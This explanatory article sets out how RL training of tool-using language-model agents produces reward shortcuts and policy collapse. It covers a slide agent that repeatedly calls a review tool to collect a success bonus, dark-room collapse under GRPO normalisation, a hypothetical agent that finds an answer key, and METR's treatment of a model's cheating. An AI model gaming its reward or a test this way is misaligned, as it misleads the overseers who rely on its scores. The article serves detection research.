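# Detecting reward shortcuts and policy collapse in tool-using agents

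## Agents, rewards and what policy collapse means

A tool-using agent is a language model that can operate other software, such as a search engine, a calculator or a slide editor. The model writes a request, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This method depends on the score reflecting how well the agent did the task. A reward shortcut is behaviour that earns a good score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Policy collapse is when an agent loses the variety of behaviour its tasks require and repeats a few actions whatever the input. A long run of identical tool calls may be a sign of either problem, both or neither.

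### One episode

Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to build slide decks. The agent has 14 tools for research, planning, slide design, rearranging the deck and final review. Its first input is a brief, which might ask for ten slides on electric-car sales for a company's board. The agent responds with one tool call, a short structured text containing a tool's name and parameters, such as `web_search` with a query. The environment, the software that runs the tools and stores the deck, executes the call and returns the result as text, along with the phase of the work, the number of slides so far and the turns remaining. The agent then writes its next call, perhaps `create_outline`, and continues until it calls `finalize`. Episodes last 20 to 35 turns.

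After every call, the environment also computes a reward. This is the change in the deck's overall quality score, plus 0.01 if the call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. A successful `finalize` earns a bonus of 0.1. For example, if a call adds a slide that raises the quality score from 0.42 to 0.47, its reward is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06.

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each input. Here, that rule is the trained model itself. It is usually written π(a | s), where s is the conversation so far and a is a possible next action. Because the policy gives probabilities, the same brief can lead to a search on one attempt and an outline on the next.

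The definition of an action depends on the purpose. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines an action as a single token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. That definition suits the mathematics of training, but it is too fine for judging whether an agent has fallen into a habit, because any rewording of a query changes the tokens. A tool-using agent's actions are more usefully counted by tool name, by tool name and arguments together, or by sequence. Suppose an episode opens with a search for "electric car sales 2025", then a search for "electric car sales Norway", then an outline. The agent has used two different actions by tool name, three by name and arguments, and one by sequence. If it begins every episode with search, search, outline, it has only one opening by sequence, however many tools that opening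 includes. The choice of count can reverse the conclusion about whether an agent is repetitive. An agent that only ever searches looks repetitive by tool name, but its queries may be as varied as its tasks.

### The score used in training and the score that matters

The training reward is the score the agent is trained to raise. The intended measure is a separate score of what the designers wanted, and they don't use this score in training. For the slide agent, an intended measure might be ratings from the people who have to present the decks.

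The gap between them is easy to see in the details of a reward. Kumar and Arunachalam's quality score is a weighted average of six components, including structural checks, whether the slides render, visual appeal and content. Within the content component, topic relevance depends on how many slides mention words from the topic. This check is sensible and carries about 7% of the total weight, but a slide can contain the words "electric car sales" without explaining anything about them. Pan and colleagues describe rewards for language-model reasoning as a proxy for the correct answer. That description applies at least as well to rewards for slide decks, which have no single correct answer.

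Rewards also differ in timing. The slide environment gives a step-level reward after each call. An outcome-level reward comes once, at the end, so it doesn't identify which of thirty calls deserved credit.

### How GRPO turns rewards into a new policy

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a training method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, introduced it, and developers soon applied it to agents. *DeepDiver* (2025) describes its use for a model that searches the web, and Kumar and Arunachalam chose it for their slides.

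The method starts by sampling several attempts at one task from the current policy. Suppose there are four, with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean, 0.6, which leaves 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.14. The result is each attempt's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

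Here the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the best attempt more probable and those in the worst attempt less probable. The two middle attempts have no effect on this update.

Older methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), from which GRPO descends, train a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation, but the advantage then carries no information about absolute quality. The best of four poor attempts gets a positive advantage, just as the best of four good ones does. Because of the division, a trivial difference in reward can also affect training as much as a large one. Rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 would have given the same advantages. With only two attempts per group, as in the slide agent's training, any difference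 in reward gives advantages of about +1 and −1. If every attempt earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

With outcome-level rewards, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless tool call in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the call that solved the task. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with step-level rewards, in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow.

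Clipping and a KL penalty both restrain the update. In the slide agent's training, clipping means that once a favoured token has become 1.2 times as probable as it was when the algorithm sampled the attempt, the objective offers no gain for raising it further in that round. The KL penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. *DeepSeekMath* applied this penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. Kumar and Arunachalam set theirs to zero, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, also omits the penalty. Without it, clipping still limits each round of updates, but nothing pulls the policy back towards its starting point over many rounds.

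### Entropy

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For actions with probabilities p(a), it is

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. Take an agent with two tools, search and a calculator. If it uses each half the time, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it searches 90% of the time, the entropy drops to about 0.33. If it always searches, the entropy is zero.

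The entropy of an agent's tool choices depends on whether it is calculated for a single input or over all tasks together. For example, if half the tasks are factual questions and half are sums, an agent might always search for the facts and always calculate the sums. Its entropy is zero for any single input, because the choice is certain, but 0.69 over the whole set. An agent that chose between the two tools by tossing a coin would also score 0.69 over the whole set, and would pick the wrong tool half the time. Because entropy measures only how varied the choices are, their quality needs separate evidence.

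### Where the two ideas come from

The word "shortcut" comes from work on image and text classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons in images where stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network scores well on new images of the same kind, but when the shapes change places, its accuracy falls to chance because it learned to use location rather than shape. The designers intended it to use shape, but nothing in the training images marked shape as the right feature.

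The same paper extends the idea to reinforcement learning with the example of an algorithm that was meant to play Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it could never lose. Geirhos and colleagues connect this with reward hacking, the common name for exploiting loopholes in a reward. In the stars and moons example, a new arrangement of shapes exposes the classifier's shortcut, but pausing avoids defeat on every Tetris board. A reward shortcut may therefore go undetected on any number of new tasks if they are scored only by the training reward, so detecting it requires a separate measure of whether the agent does the intended task.

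"Policy collapse" has a separate origin. Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, credit Dohare and colleagues (2023) with showing that PPO's performance can collapse when training goes on for longer. Elsayed and colleagues reproduced the effect in several simulated physical-control tasks, where the score, averaged over 30 runs, rose and then gradually fell. They left out the tasks where no collapse occurred, so their curves are weak evidence of how common it is. During the decline, the network's weights grew large and each update changed the policy more. Capping the size of the weights mitigated the collapse and let performance keep improving. The reward was the same with and without the cap, which suggests that the optimisation caused the collapse.

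In that older usage, collapse means a fall in performance. For tool-using agents, a narrower meaning is more helpful, in which the agent loses useful variety, repeats a few actions whatever the task requires, and performs worse as a result. This definition excludes specialisation, where an agent repeats actions without harm, and falls in score without repetition, which must have another cause.

### Either fault can occur without the other

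In the slide environment, a successful call earns a step reward of 0.01 even if it leaves the deck unchanged. An agent trained on that reward alone might read the same slide over and over with `get_slide_content`. Thirty such calls would earn 0.30 without improving the deck. This agent would have both a reward shortcut and a collapsed policy.

Suppose another agent swaps two slides and swaps them back, duplicates a slide and deletes the copy, reads a slide, then reviews the deck. The changes in quality cancel out, but the agent still collects 0.01 per call. It uses many tools, so a check on variety would be unlikely to flag it, yet it too has done no useful work. A good deck would earn considerably more than either routine, but the routines require no skill. Reward hacking also takes several forms in real training runs. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes examples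 from reinforcement learning for slide generation that include cutting off overlong content and manipulating the spacing.

A policy can also collapse without a shortcut. An agent might get stuck repeating failed searches, at −0.02 each, so that the training reward falls and the deck gets worse. A shortcut by definition earns training reward, so it can't explain a reward that falls and stays down. *Zero Collapse* (2026) reports falls of this kind in a simulated auction whose reward jumps at certain points. At one learning rate, all three runs of a basic training method improved briefly and then dropped to near-zero reward, while a more elaborate method collapsed after substantial learning. These are collapses in the older sense, since the evidence concerns reward and not the variety of actions. A Microsoft engineering post (2026) identifies a cause specific to tool-using agents, which is growing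 variance concentrated in contexts that involve tools. This variance can build up gradually late in training.

An agent can have a narrow policy without having either fault. If every task is a sum, an agent that always calls the calculator has zero entropy in its choice of tool and is working correctly. Training can also concentrate a policy in a way that helps. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO made the most common answer among several samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. Its explanation is that training moved probability towards correct answers the model could already produce. The trained policy was probably narrower, but its accuracy on a benchmark of school mathematics rose from 82.9% to 88.2%.

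"Action collapse" is different from policy collapse. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a geometric pattern inside a policy network. When several situations have the same best action, the network's last-layer activations for them converge on a common point, and the points for different actions spread as far apart in angle as possible. The pattern appeared in a small grid world and a car-racing game where the agent had learned well, but not in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. It accompanies good policies, and an agent that shows it may still use every available action.

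### Three measures

Detecting shortcuts and policy collapse takes more than one measure, because an agent can earn a high training reward through a shortcut, and a good specialist can have low entropy. Action coverage measures how much of the available action space the agent uses, and how evenly. Tests of changed input check whether the agent's choices stay stable when the change is irrelevant to the task and shift when it is relevant. Regret is how far the agent's average score falls below a strong baseline's on the same tasks.

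## How a reward shortcut narrows an agent's behaviour

A reward shortcut can lead to policy collapse when one easy action earns reward more reliably than doing the actual task. Training makes the agent choose that action more often, so it has fewer chances to improve at anything else. Kumar and Arunachalam observed the shortcut and the collapse together in one long training run of their slide-making agent.

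### From a working agent to one repeated call

The run lasted 1,000 steps, each an update to the model's weights, and its prompts came from 48 expert demonstrations. On 48 business briefs, the untuned base model scored 0.544 out of 1 for deck quality. The copy saved at step 200 scored 0.724 and finished 95.8% of the decks. The copies saved at steps 300 and 1,000 scored zero and finished none.

At step 300, the agent took two productive actions and then called `review_deck` for the remaining 33 turns of an episode. At step 1,000, it called the tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. `review_deck` is meant for quality control, but it reports success whatever state the deck is in. Each call therefore earned the 0.01 bonus for a successful action, and 35 calls earned 0.35. The more productive tools could fail, with a penalty of 0.02 each time.

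Meanwhile, the training reward rose:

| Training steps | Average reward | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −1.188 | −0.750 |
| 100–149 | −0.933 | −1.188 | −0.625 |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | −1.063 | −0.250 |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | −0.875 | −0.188 |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | −0.750 | −0.063 |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | −0.688 | 0.000 |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | −0.313 | 0.000 |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | −0.375 | 0.000 |

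Between steps 200 and 300, the reward rose while deck quality fell from its best value to zero, so selecting the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have given a useless one.

The rewards in the table are negative because the training code used its own penalties. It gave −2 for output it could not read as a tool call, −1 for a call that failed, and a positive score for a successful action. Yet no value in the table is above zero. Kumar and Arunachalam attribute the highs of 0.000 to successful reviews that changed nothing. Allowing for rounding, every low and high is also a multiple of 1/16, as averages of sixteen scores of 0, −1 and −2 would be. So the rise in reward probably came mostly from avoiding penalties, and the 0.01 bonus may have mattered less than the fact that `review_deck` never fails. Learning to avoid failed calls would also explain why the agent improved at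 first, since the base model had left 14 of its 48 decks unfinished.

Rewards still varied a good deal around step 300, which Kumar and Arunachalam initially misread as a sign of healthy variety in the agent's behaviour. When they tested the checkpoint, they found that the variation came from leftover habits of the base model, not from anything useful the agent had learned. A mixture of failed calls and safe calls produces as much variation in reward as a mixture of good and bad slides.

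They give three causes for the collapse. The run had no KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point. The 0.01 bonus made risk-free tools attractive. With only two attempts per group, the advantages could not reflect the size of a difference in reward. They did not vary these factors one at a time, so their data can't show how much each contributed.

The step reward had seemed safe because rewarding an agent for changes in a quality score is a form of potential-based reward shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee doesn't extend to the 0.01 bonus, which the agent earns whether or not quality changes. Making good slides was still the better policy, since a deck with a quality of 0.724 earns 0.724 from changes in quality alone, about twice what 35 reviews earn. An explanation of the collapse therefore has to show why training moved away from that policy.

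### When the safe tool pays better

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe tool always pays 0.01, while a productive tool pays 0.10 when it succeeds and costs 0.02 when it fails. If the productive tool succeeds with probability p, its average reward is

0.10p − 0.02(1 − p) = 0.12p − 0.02

The productive tool's average reward equals the safe tool's reward of 0.01 when the success rate p is 0.25. Below that rate, the safe tool gives more reward. A beginner that succeeds 20% of the time averages 0.004 from the productive tool, less than half the safe tool's reward, so it has a reason to avoid the productive tool. With the same rewards, an expert that succeeds 80% of the time averages 0.076 from the productive tool, more than seven times the safe tool's reward.

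This comparison counts only the immediate reward. An outline may earn little when the agent writes it but lead to good slides that earn a lot later. A training method that credits the outline with those later gains, instead of scoring each call separately, would lower the break-even point.

Groups of two attempts raise the break-even point to 50%. Suppose one attempt uses the safe tool and the other uses the productive tool. The productive call gets an advantage of +1 if it succeeds, because it then has the higher reward, and −1 if it fails. If it succeeds with probability p, its average advantage is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. A larger reward for success does not change this threshold. Raising that reward from 0.10 to 1.00 would lower the ordinary break-even point to about 3% but leave the one for groups of two at 50%. When both attempts use the productive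 tool and only one succeeds, the two advantages cancel out for the choice of tool, although the agent can still learn what the successful call did differently.

This supports Kumar and Arunachalam's view that small groups contributed to the collapse. It also means a smaller bonus would not have helped, as long as a safe call still scored higher than a failed one.

### Why the agent stops practising

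A language model produces a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Applied to whole actions, with z_a as the logit of action a, the policy is

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Write r(a) for the average reward of action a, and J for the average reward of the whole policy. The slope of J with respect to one logit is then

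∂J/∂z_a = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

Policy-gradient training moves each logit in the direction of this slope. An action whose reward is below the policy's average loses probability. The factor π(a) also makes the update small for an action the agent rarely takes.

In the example, suppose the agent uses each tool half the time and succeeds with the productive one 20% of the time. The policy's average reward is then 0.007. The slope is 0.5 × (0.004 − 0.007) = −0.0015 for the productive tool and +0.0015 for the safe tool, so the update shifts the policy toward the safe tool.

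Now suppose that many such updates have reduced the productive tool to 1% of the agent's actions, and that its success rate then improves to 50%, perhaps because the tool has become easier to use. The productive tool now averages 0.04, four times as much as the safe one. Training therefore raises its probability again, but slowly, because the slope is only 0.01 × (0.04 − 0.0103), or about 0.0003. At a probability of 50%, the slope would have been 0.0075, about 25 times larger.

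Without outside help, the success rate is unlikely to improve, because the agent has to make slides before training can reinforce the ones that worked. If it makes a productive call on 1% of turns, a 35-turn episode contains 0.35 such calls on average. If training compares two sampled calls at a time, only about 2% of the pairs contain both tools. Nearly all the rest contain two safe calls with identical rewards, and the model learns nothing from them. An agent that stops making slides at a 20% success rate may never reach the 50% at which making them would earn more reward than the safe calls.

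A further problem is that successful and failed calls to the same tool have much of their text in common. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which studies entropy in the training of agents, gives conditions under which failures drag successes down with them. Let g_i be the gradient that would make attempt i more probable. When the algorithm trains on a whole group, the log-probability of attempt i changes at a rate proportional to

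Σ A_j ⟨g_i, g_j⟩

where A_j is the advantage of attempt j and the angle brackets denote the inner product, a measure of how far two gradients point the same way. Consider one successful attempt with an advantage of +1 and a gradient of length 1, and one failed attempt with an advantage of −1 and a gradient of length 3. If the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.9, the sum for the successful attempt is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. The successful attempt becomes less probable, even though its advantage is positive. This requires similar gradients and failures that dominate the update, and both are plausible for a beginner whose good and bad slide calls look almost the same. Probability then moves to text outside the group, which might include a call to a safer tool.

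### Why entropy falls during training

Entropy tends to fall during reinforcement learning even when the reward has no obvious flaw. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explained this with a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. If an update changes the logits by small amounts Δz_a, the entropy changes by approximately

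ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δz_a)

where the covariance is over actions drawn from the policy. In policy-gradient methods, the change in an action's logit is proportional to its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the actions that are already probable also have the higher advantages. When a rare action has a high advantage, entropy rises.

An agent that searches 90% of the time and uses a calculator 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.325. If searching has an advantage of 0.1 and the calculator −0.9, and the update changes each logit by a tenth of its action's advantage, the covariance is about 0.02, so entropy falls by about 0.02. If the advantages have the opposite signs, entropy rises by about the same amount. Training therefore tends to reinforce itself, because an action it has made common lowers entropy further for as long as that action earns more reward than average. `review_deck` was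 such an action late in the slide agent's run, when the alternatives were mostly failed calls.

Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. A likely reason is that a pretrained model's more probable answers also tend to be its better ones. Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025) reports that the experiments covered eleven open models from four families, all without a KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual improvement. Cui and colleagues fitted the relationship between performance R and entropy H with the equation

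R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are constants for a given set-up. On this account, models trade entropy for performance, and performance reaches its ceiling of b − a when the entropy runs out.

Another method limits updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, reports that this method raised the average score across seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 with ordinary GRPO to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

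Later experiments support the link between advantages and entropy but cast doubt on the trade-off between entropy and performance. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems. They too found that tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of the fall in entropy. But when they added a bonus that held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a competition-mathematics benchmark kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. The correlation between entropy and average score during training ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, and was only 0.09 on a standard set of mathematics problems, so one equation is unlikely to describe the relationship on all of them.

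The settings of the training algorithm also affect entropy. With the usual clipping limit of 1.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.80 to 0.96 in one round, but from 0.01 only to 0.012. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 1.28, entropy rose instead of collapsing. Less varied training data mostly lowered entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the clipping limits changed a small model's entropy even when its rewards were random. Random rewards contain no shortcut to learn, so a fall in entropy alone does not show that an agent has found one.

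A model with low entropy can still work well. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods, including one that brought entropy close to zero early in training. Models trained with that method still solved 61.0% of a set of mathematics problems at 3 billion parameters and 71.0% at 7 billion. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes similar runs in which low entropy accompanied useful specialisation. It recommends interpreting entropy alongside performance on separate validation tasks.

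These studies also measure token entropy, but policy collapse in a tool-using agent concerns its actions. A model might word its reasoning in many ways and still make the same tool call every time.

### Why shrinking the extra reward may not help

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows why reducing a small bonus that causes trouble can fail to solve the problem when an algorithm divides by the standard deviation of a group. The title refers to a philosophical puzzle about why agents that try to minimise surprise don't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

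Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks in which an episode lasts up to 50 steps. Completing the task paid 10 and failing paid 0. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, including its location and whether any objects would be visible. A rule scored each prediction from 0 to 1, written Φ_t for step t, and the agent received an extra reward for improving on its previous score:

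λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

with the coefficient λ set to 0.1. Over an episode, the intermediate scores cancel and leave λ(Φ_T − Φ_0), where T is the last step. The total can therefore never exceed 0.1 in size, a hundredth of the reward for completing the task. It looks too small to distract the agent.

That reasoning breaks down when every attempt in a group fails. Let C be the shared reward for failure and s_i the total change in attempt i's prediction score, so that the attempt's reward is R_i = C + λs_i. The mean of the group is C + λs̄, where s̄ is the average of the s_i. The standard deviation is λσ_s, where σ_s is the standard deviation of the s_i. The advantage is therefore

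A_i = λ(s_i − s̄) / λσ_s = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s

and the coefficient has disappeared.

Suppose the prediction scores of four failed attempts improve by 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the extra rewards are 0.05, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01. Lowering λ to 0.01 makes them ten times smaller, but the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 in both cases. If the first attempt had completed the task with λ at 0.1, its reward would have been 10.05 and the advantages would have been about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The extra reward therefore has little effect on the advantages when a group contains both successes and failures, but determines them entirely when every attempt fails.

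The cancellation requires the prediction rewards to vary by much more than the tiny constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which was a millionth in Wang's experiments. The environment also subtracted 0.1 from the reward for invalid actions. If those penalties account for most of the variation, they determine the advantages instead, again independently of λ. Changing λ makes a difference only when penalties and prediction rewards vary by similar amounts.

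Wang's software also computes the mean and standard deviation over the individual steps of all four attempts, up to 200 values, rather than over the four episode totals. The coefficient cancels in the same way, because it multiplies the prediction reward at every step. But the larger pool permits more extreme advantages, up to about 14 for 200 steps compared with 1.5 for four totals. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured positive and negative advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9.

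Wang tested the prediction that the coefficient λ would not matter by training agents with 4 billion parameters at λ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, respectively, with no trend over this tenfold range. Final success rates were 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%, compared with 49.5% for an agent that never received the extra reward.

Collapse also occurred at all three model sizes:

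| Model size | Success without the extra reward | Early peak with it | First check at zero success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 17.9% | none | step 30 |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 34.4% at step 25 | step 85 |
| 8 billion | 45.0% | 40.6% at step 20 | step 65 |

The success rates without the extra reward come from 140 test games after training, and the early peaks come from smaller checks of 32 games during training. Before the runs finished, Wang publicly predicted that weaker models would collapse sooner and the largest would collapse last, but the largest model collapsed before the middle one. Wang's revised explanation is that the timing depends on how fast a model learns the task relative to how fast it learns to be predictable, and that a larger model does both faster.

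The collapse is a feedback loop. When all the attempts in a group fail, the advantages reward predictable outcomes, so the agent moves towards familiar situations where its predictions come true. Fewer attempts succeed there, so more groups consist only of failures. In one run, the share of such groups rose from 50–60% to 100%, at which point the task reward no longer influenced training. All three models ended up predicting perfectly but using all 50 steps without completing any tasks. In a replay, a collapsed agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one.

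The entropy of the models' output rose again after the collapse, but task performance did not recover. The agents still varied their wording, but they had stopped varying their behaviour.

The extra reward also caused failure in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but in different ways. With the large version of the catalogue, the agent matched its baseline for about 60 steps, but its success rate was zero from about step 105. With the small version, it never started to improve. WebShop gives partial credit, so groups in which every attempt failed completely did not form there. Wang's explanation is that differences in prediction could still outweigh small differences in the task score.

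These results come from one researcher, one family of models and one kind of prediction reward, and most settings had a single run. The algebra holds regardless, but the timing of the collapse might differ in other experiments. The strongest evidence for the mechanism is that performance stayed level with the baseline when Wang kept the extra reward and removed only the division by the standard deviation.

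The policies in Wang's experiments collapsed despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, so a weak penalty might not have prevented the slide agent's collapse either. The slide agent's groups of two are also an extreme case of the same cancellation.

### When the task gradient is too weak

An agent can also lose useful behaviour when no extra reward draws it away. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) explain this in *RAGEN-2* as a problem of signal and noise. They split each update into a task gradient, which comes from differences in reward, and a regularisation gradient, which comes from terms such as the KL penalty or a bonus for high entropy. These terms don't depend on whether the agent did the task well.

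For a task x with G attempts, the task gradient is the average of each attempt's advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability:

g_task(x) = (1/G) Σ A_i ∇ ln π(τ_i | x)

Here τ_i is attempt i, and its advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of an average of products like this one, and gives

|g_task(x)| ≤ C √Var(R | x)

where Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for task x, and C depends on the size of the log-probability gradients. Suppose success pays 1 and failure 0. If half the attempts succeed, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5. If 2% succeed, it is 0.14, and if none succeed, it is zero. The upper limit on the task gradient shrinks in proportion, while the regularisation gradient stays the same.

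Wang, Gui and colleagues checked this by sorting tasks into six equal groups by the variance of their rewards. The task gradient grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest, while the regularisation gradient stayed flat. They describe the lowest group inconsistently, saying in one place that the task gradient nearly vanishes and in another that it remains substantial but carries almost no useful signal. Either way, updates on those tasks teach the agent little about how to do them.

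Over many such updates, regularisation pushes the model's reasoning towards patterns that suit every task equally. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this template collapse. The reasoning still varies when the model attempts one task several times, so its entropy can stay high, but it gradually depends less on which task the model is doing. They track this loss with mutual information. Their evidence covers the reasoning text, not the choice of tools, so it doesn't directly show that actions become repetitive.

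They also tested the effect of variance by dividing the tasks into quarters by reward variance and training a separate model on each. Performance declined steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. In other experiments, they discarded low-variance tasks before each update. With PPO, this raised the best success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model on the puzzle game Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. With GRPO, the average over four environments rose by 3.7 percentage points, though one score fell by 3.0. The benefit disappeared in a navigation game when most moves had random results, because luck then produced much of the variance. High reward variance is useful only if it reflects how well the agent acted, which is also why the slide agent's varied rewards were misleading.

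*RAGEN-2* and Wang's dark-room paper analyse different advantage formulas. *RAGEN-2* subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward produce small task gradients. With the division, even a small and irrelevant difference can dominate the update. The two formulas agree only when every reward in the group is the same, which makes the task gradient zero.

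A run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* may have reached that point. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the collapse, most updates contained no differences in reward for the model to learn from. The run used the covariance method that Cui and colleagues had proposed for preserving entropy, but it was inactive in most of those updates.

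A KL penalty may not help an agent recover once it has collapsed, even though the penalty pulls the policy back towards a model that still used all its tools. Wang's collapsed agents had such a penalty, and one of them trained for another 120 steps without recovering. *RAGEN-2* likewise found that adjusting the KL penalty mostly kept the policy close to its starting point and did little to make its reasoning depend on the task.

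### Shortcuts that leave behaviour varied

Shortcuts narrow behaviour when a single action earns the most reward. If several actions earn the same reward for no work, training does not favour one over the others. Suppose five of the slide agent's 14 tools always succeeded and changed nothing. With equal advantages, an update that moves each logit in proportion to its action's advantage would raise all five logits by the same amount and leave their relative probabilities unchanged. An agent that used only these five tools, in equal proportion, would produce no slides but still look moderately varied, with an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, compared with a maximum of 2.64 for all 14 tools.

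Other shortcuts require varied actions. To find an answer key, an agent may have to list files, read code and write a script, and the right sequence will differ between tasks. Its actions could be as diverse as those of an agent that solves the tasks as intended.

Shortcuts can have a large effect on a measured score. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Cheating on a test doesn't prove that training rewarded the same behaviour. But counting the model's actions would not have shown which estimate to believe, because a varied series of commands can lead to an honest solution or to a way around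 the task.

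## Measuring how much of the action space an agent uses

Action coverage is the easiest of the three measures to collect because it requires only a log of the agent's calls. The several formulas for it can give very different results for the same log.

### From a log of calls to a number

The simplest formula gives the share of available actions that the agent has used at least once. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, write it for step t as

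C_t = |{a ∈ A : N_t(a) > 0}| / |A|

where A is the set of available actions and N_t(a) is the number of times the agent has chosen action a so far.

Suppose an agent has four tools and makes 1,000 calls, 970 to the first tool and 10 to each of the others. The share of tools it has used at least once is 4/4, or 100%. An agent that called each tool 250 times would get the same score.

Entropy separates the two agents because it takes account of frequency. With p(a) as the share of calls that go to action a, the first agent's entropy is

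H = −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.030 + 0.138 = 0.168

The second agent's entropy is ln 4, or 1.386. These values are hard to interpret on their own, but the exponential of the entropy turns them into a number of tools:

N_eff = exp(H)

The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of actions, meaning the number of equally used actions that would have the same entropy. It is 4 for the second agent and exp(0.168), or about 1.2, for the first. It is exactly 1 for the slide agent's final behavior of making 35 calls to `review_deck`.

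The share of actions ever used is still useful when one trial is enough to learn what an action does, because it counts each action the agent has tried at least once. But a single stray call can raise it, and it depends heavily on the length of the log. An agent that uses a tool in 1% of its calls has a 37% chance of not using it in any given 100 calls.

### Episodes, repeats and sequences

The number of unique tools per episode is how many different tools an agent calls in an episode, averaged over episodes. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses this count but excludes the tool that submits the final answer, since every completed episode needs it. The count rises with episode length. If the agent that makes 97% of its calls to one tool chose each call independently, it would use about 1.5 different tools in an episode of 20 calls and 2.9 in an episode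 of 100.

None of these measures takes account of order. The repetition rate does. For an episode of T calls, it is the share of calls after the first that repeat the previous action:

Rep = (number of steps t from 2 to T with a_t = a_(t−1)) / (T − 1)

Wang's collapsed household agent had a rate of 93%, which shows an obvious habit. A low rate is less informative, because an agent that always alternates between two tools scores zero.

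Counting short sequences of calls instead of single calls can detect longer routines. The distinct n-gram ratio divides the number of different sequences of length n by the total number of sequences of that length. In the log search, search, outline, search, search, outline, three of the five consecutive pairs are different, so the ratio for pairs is 0.6. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) applies this ratio to the words of a model's reasoning, but it works the same way for tool calls. The ratio falls automatically as the log grows, so comparisons need logs of equal length. With 14 tools there are only 196 possible pairs, so a log with 1,000 pairs can't score above 0.2. The effective number of pairs, calculated from the pairs' frequencies, depends on length in a similar way, but less strongly.

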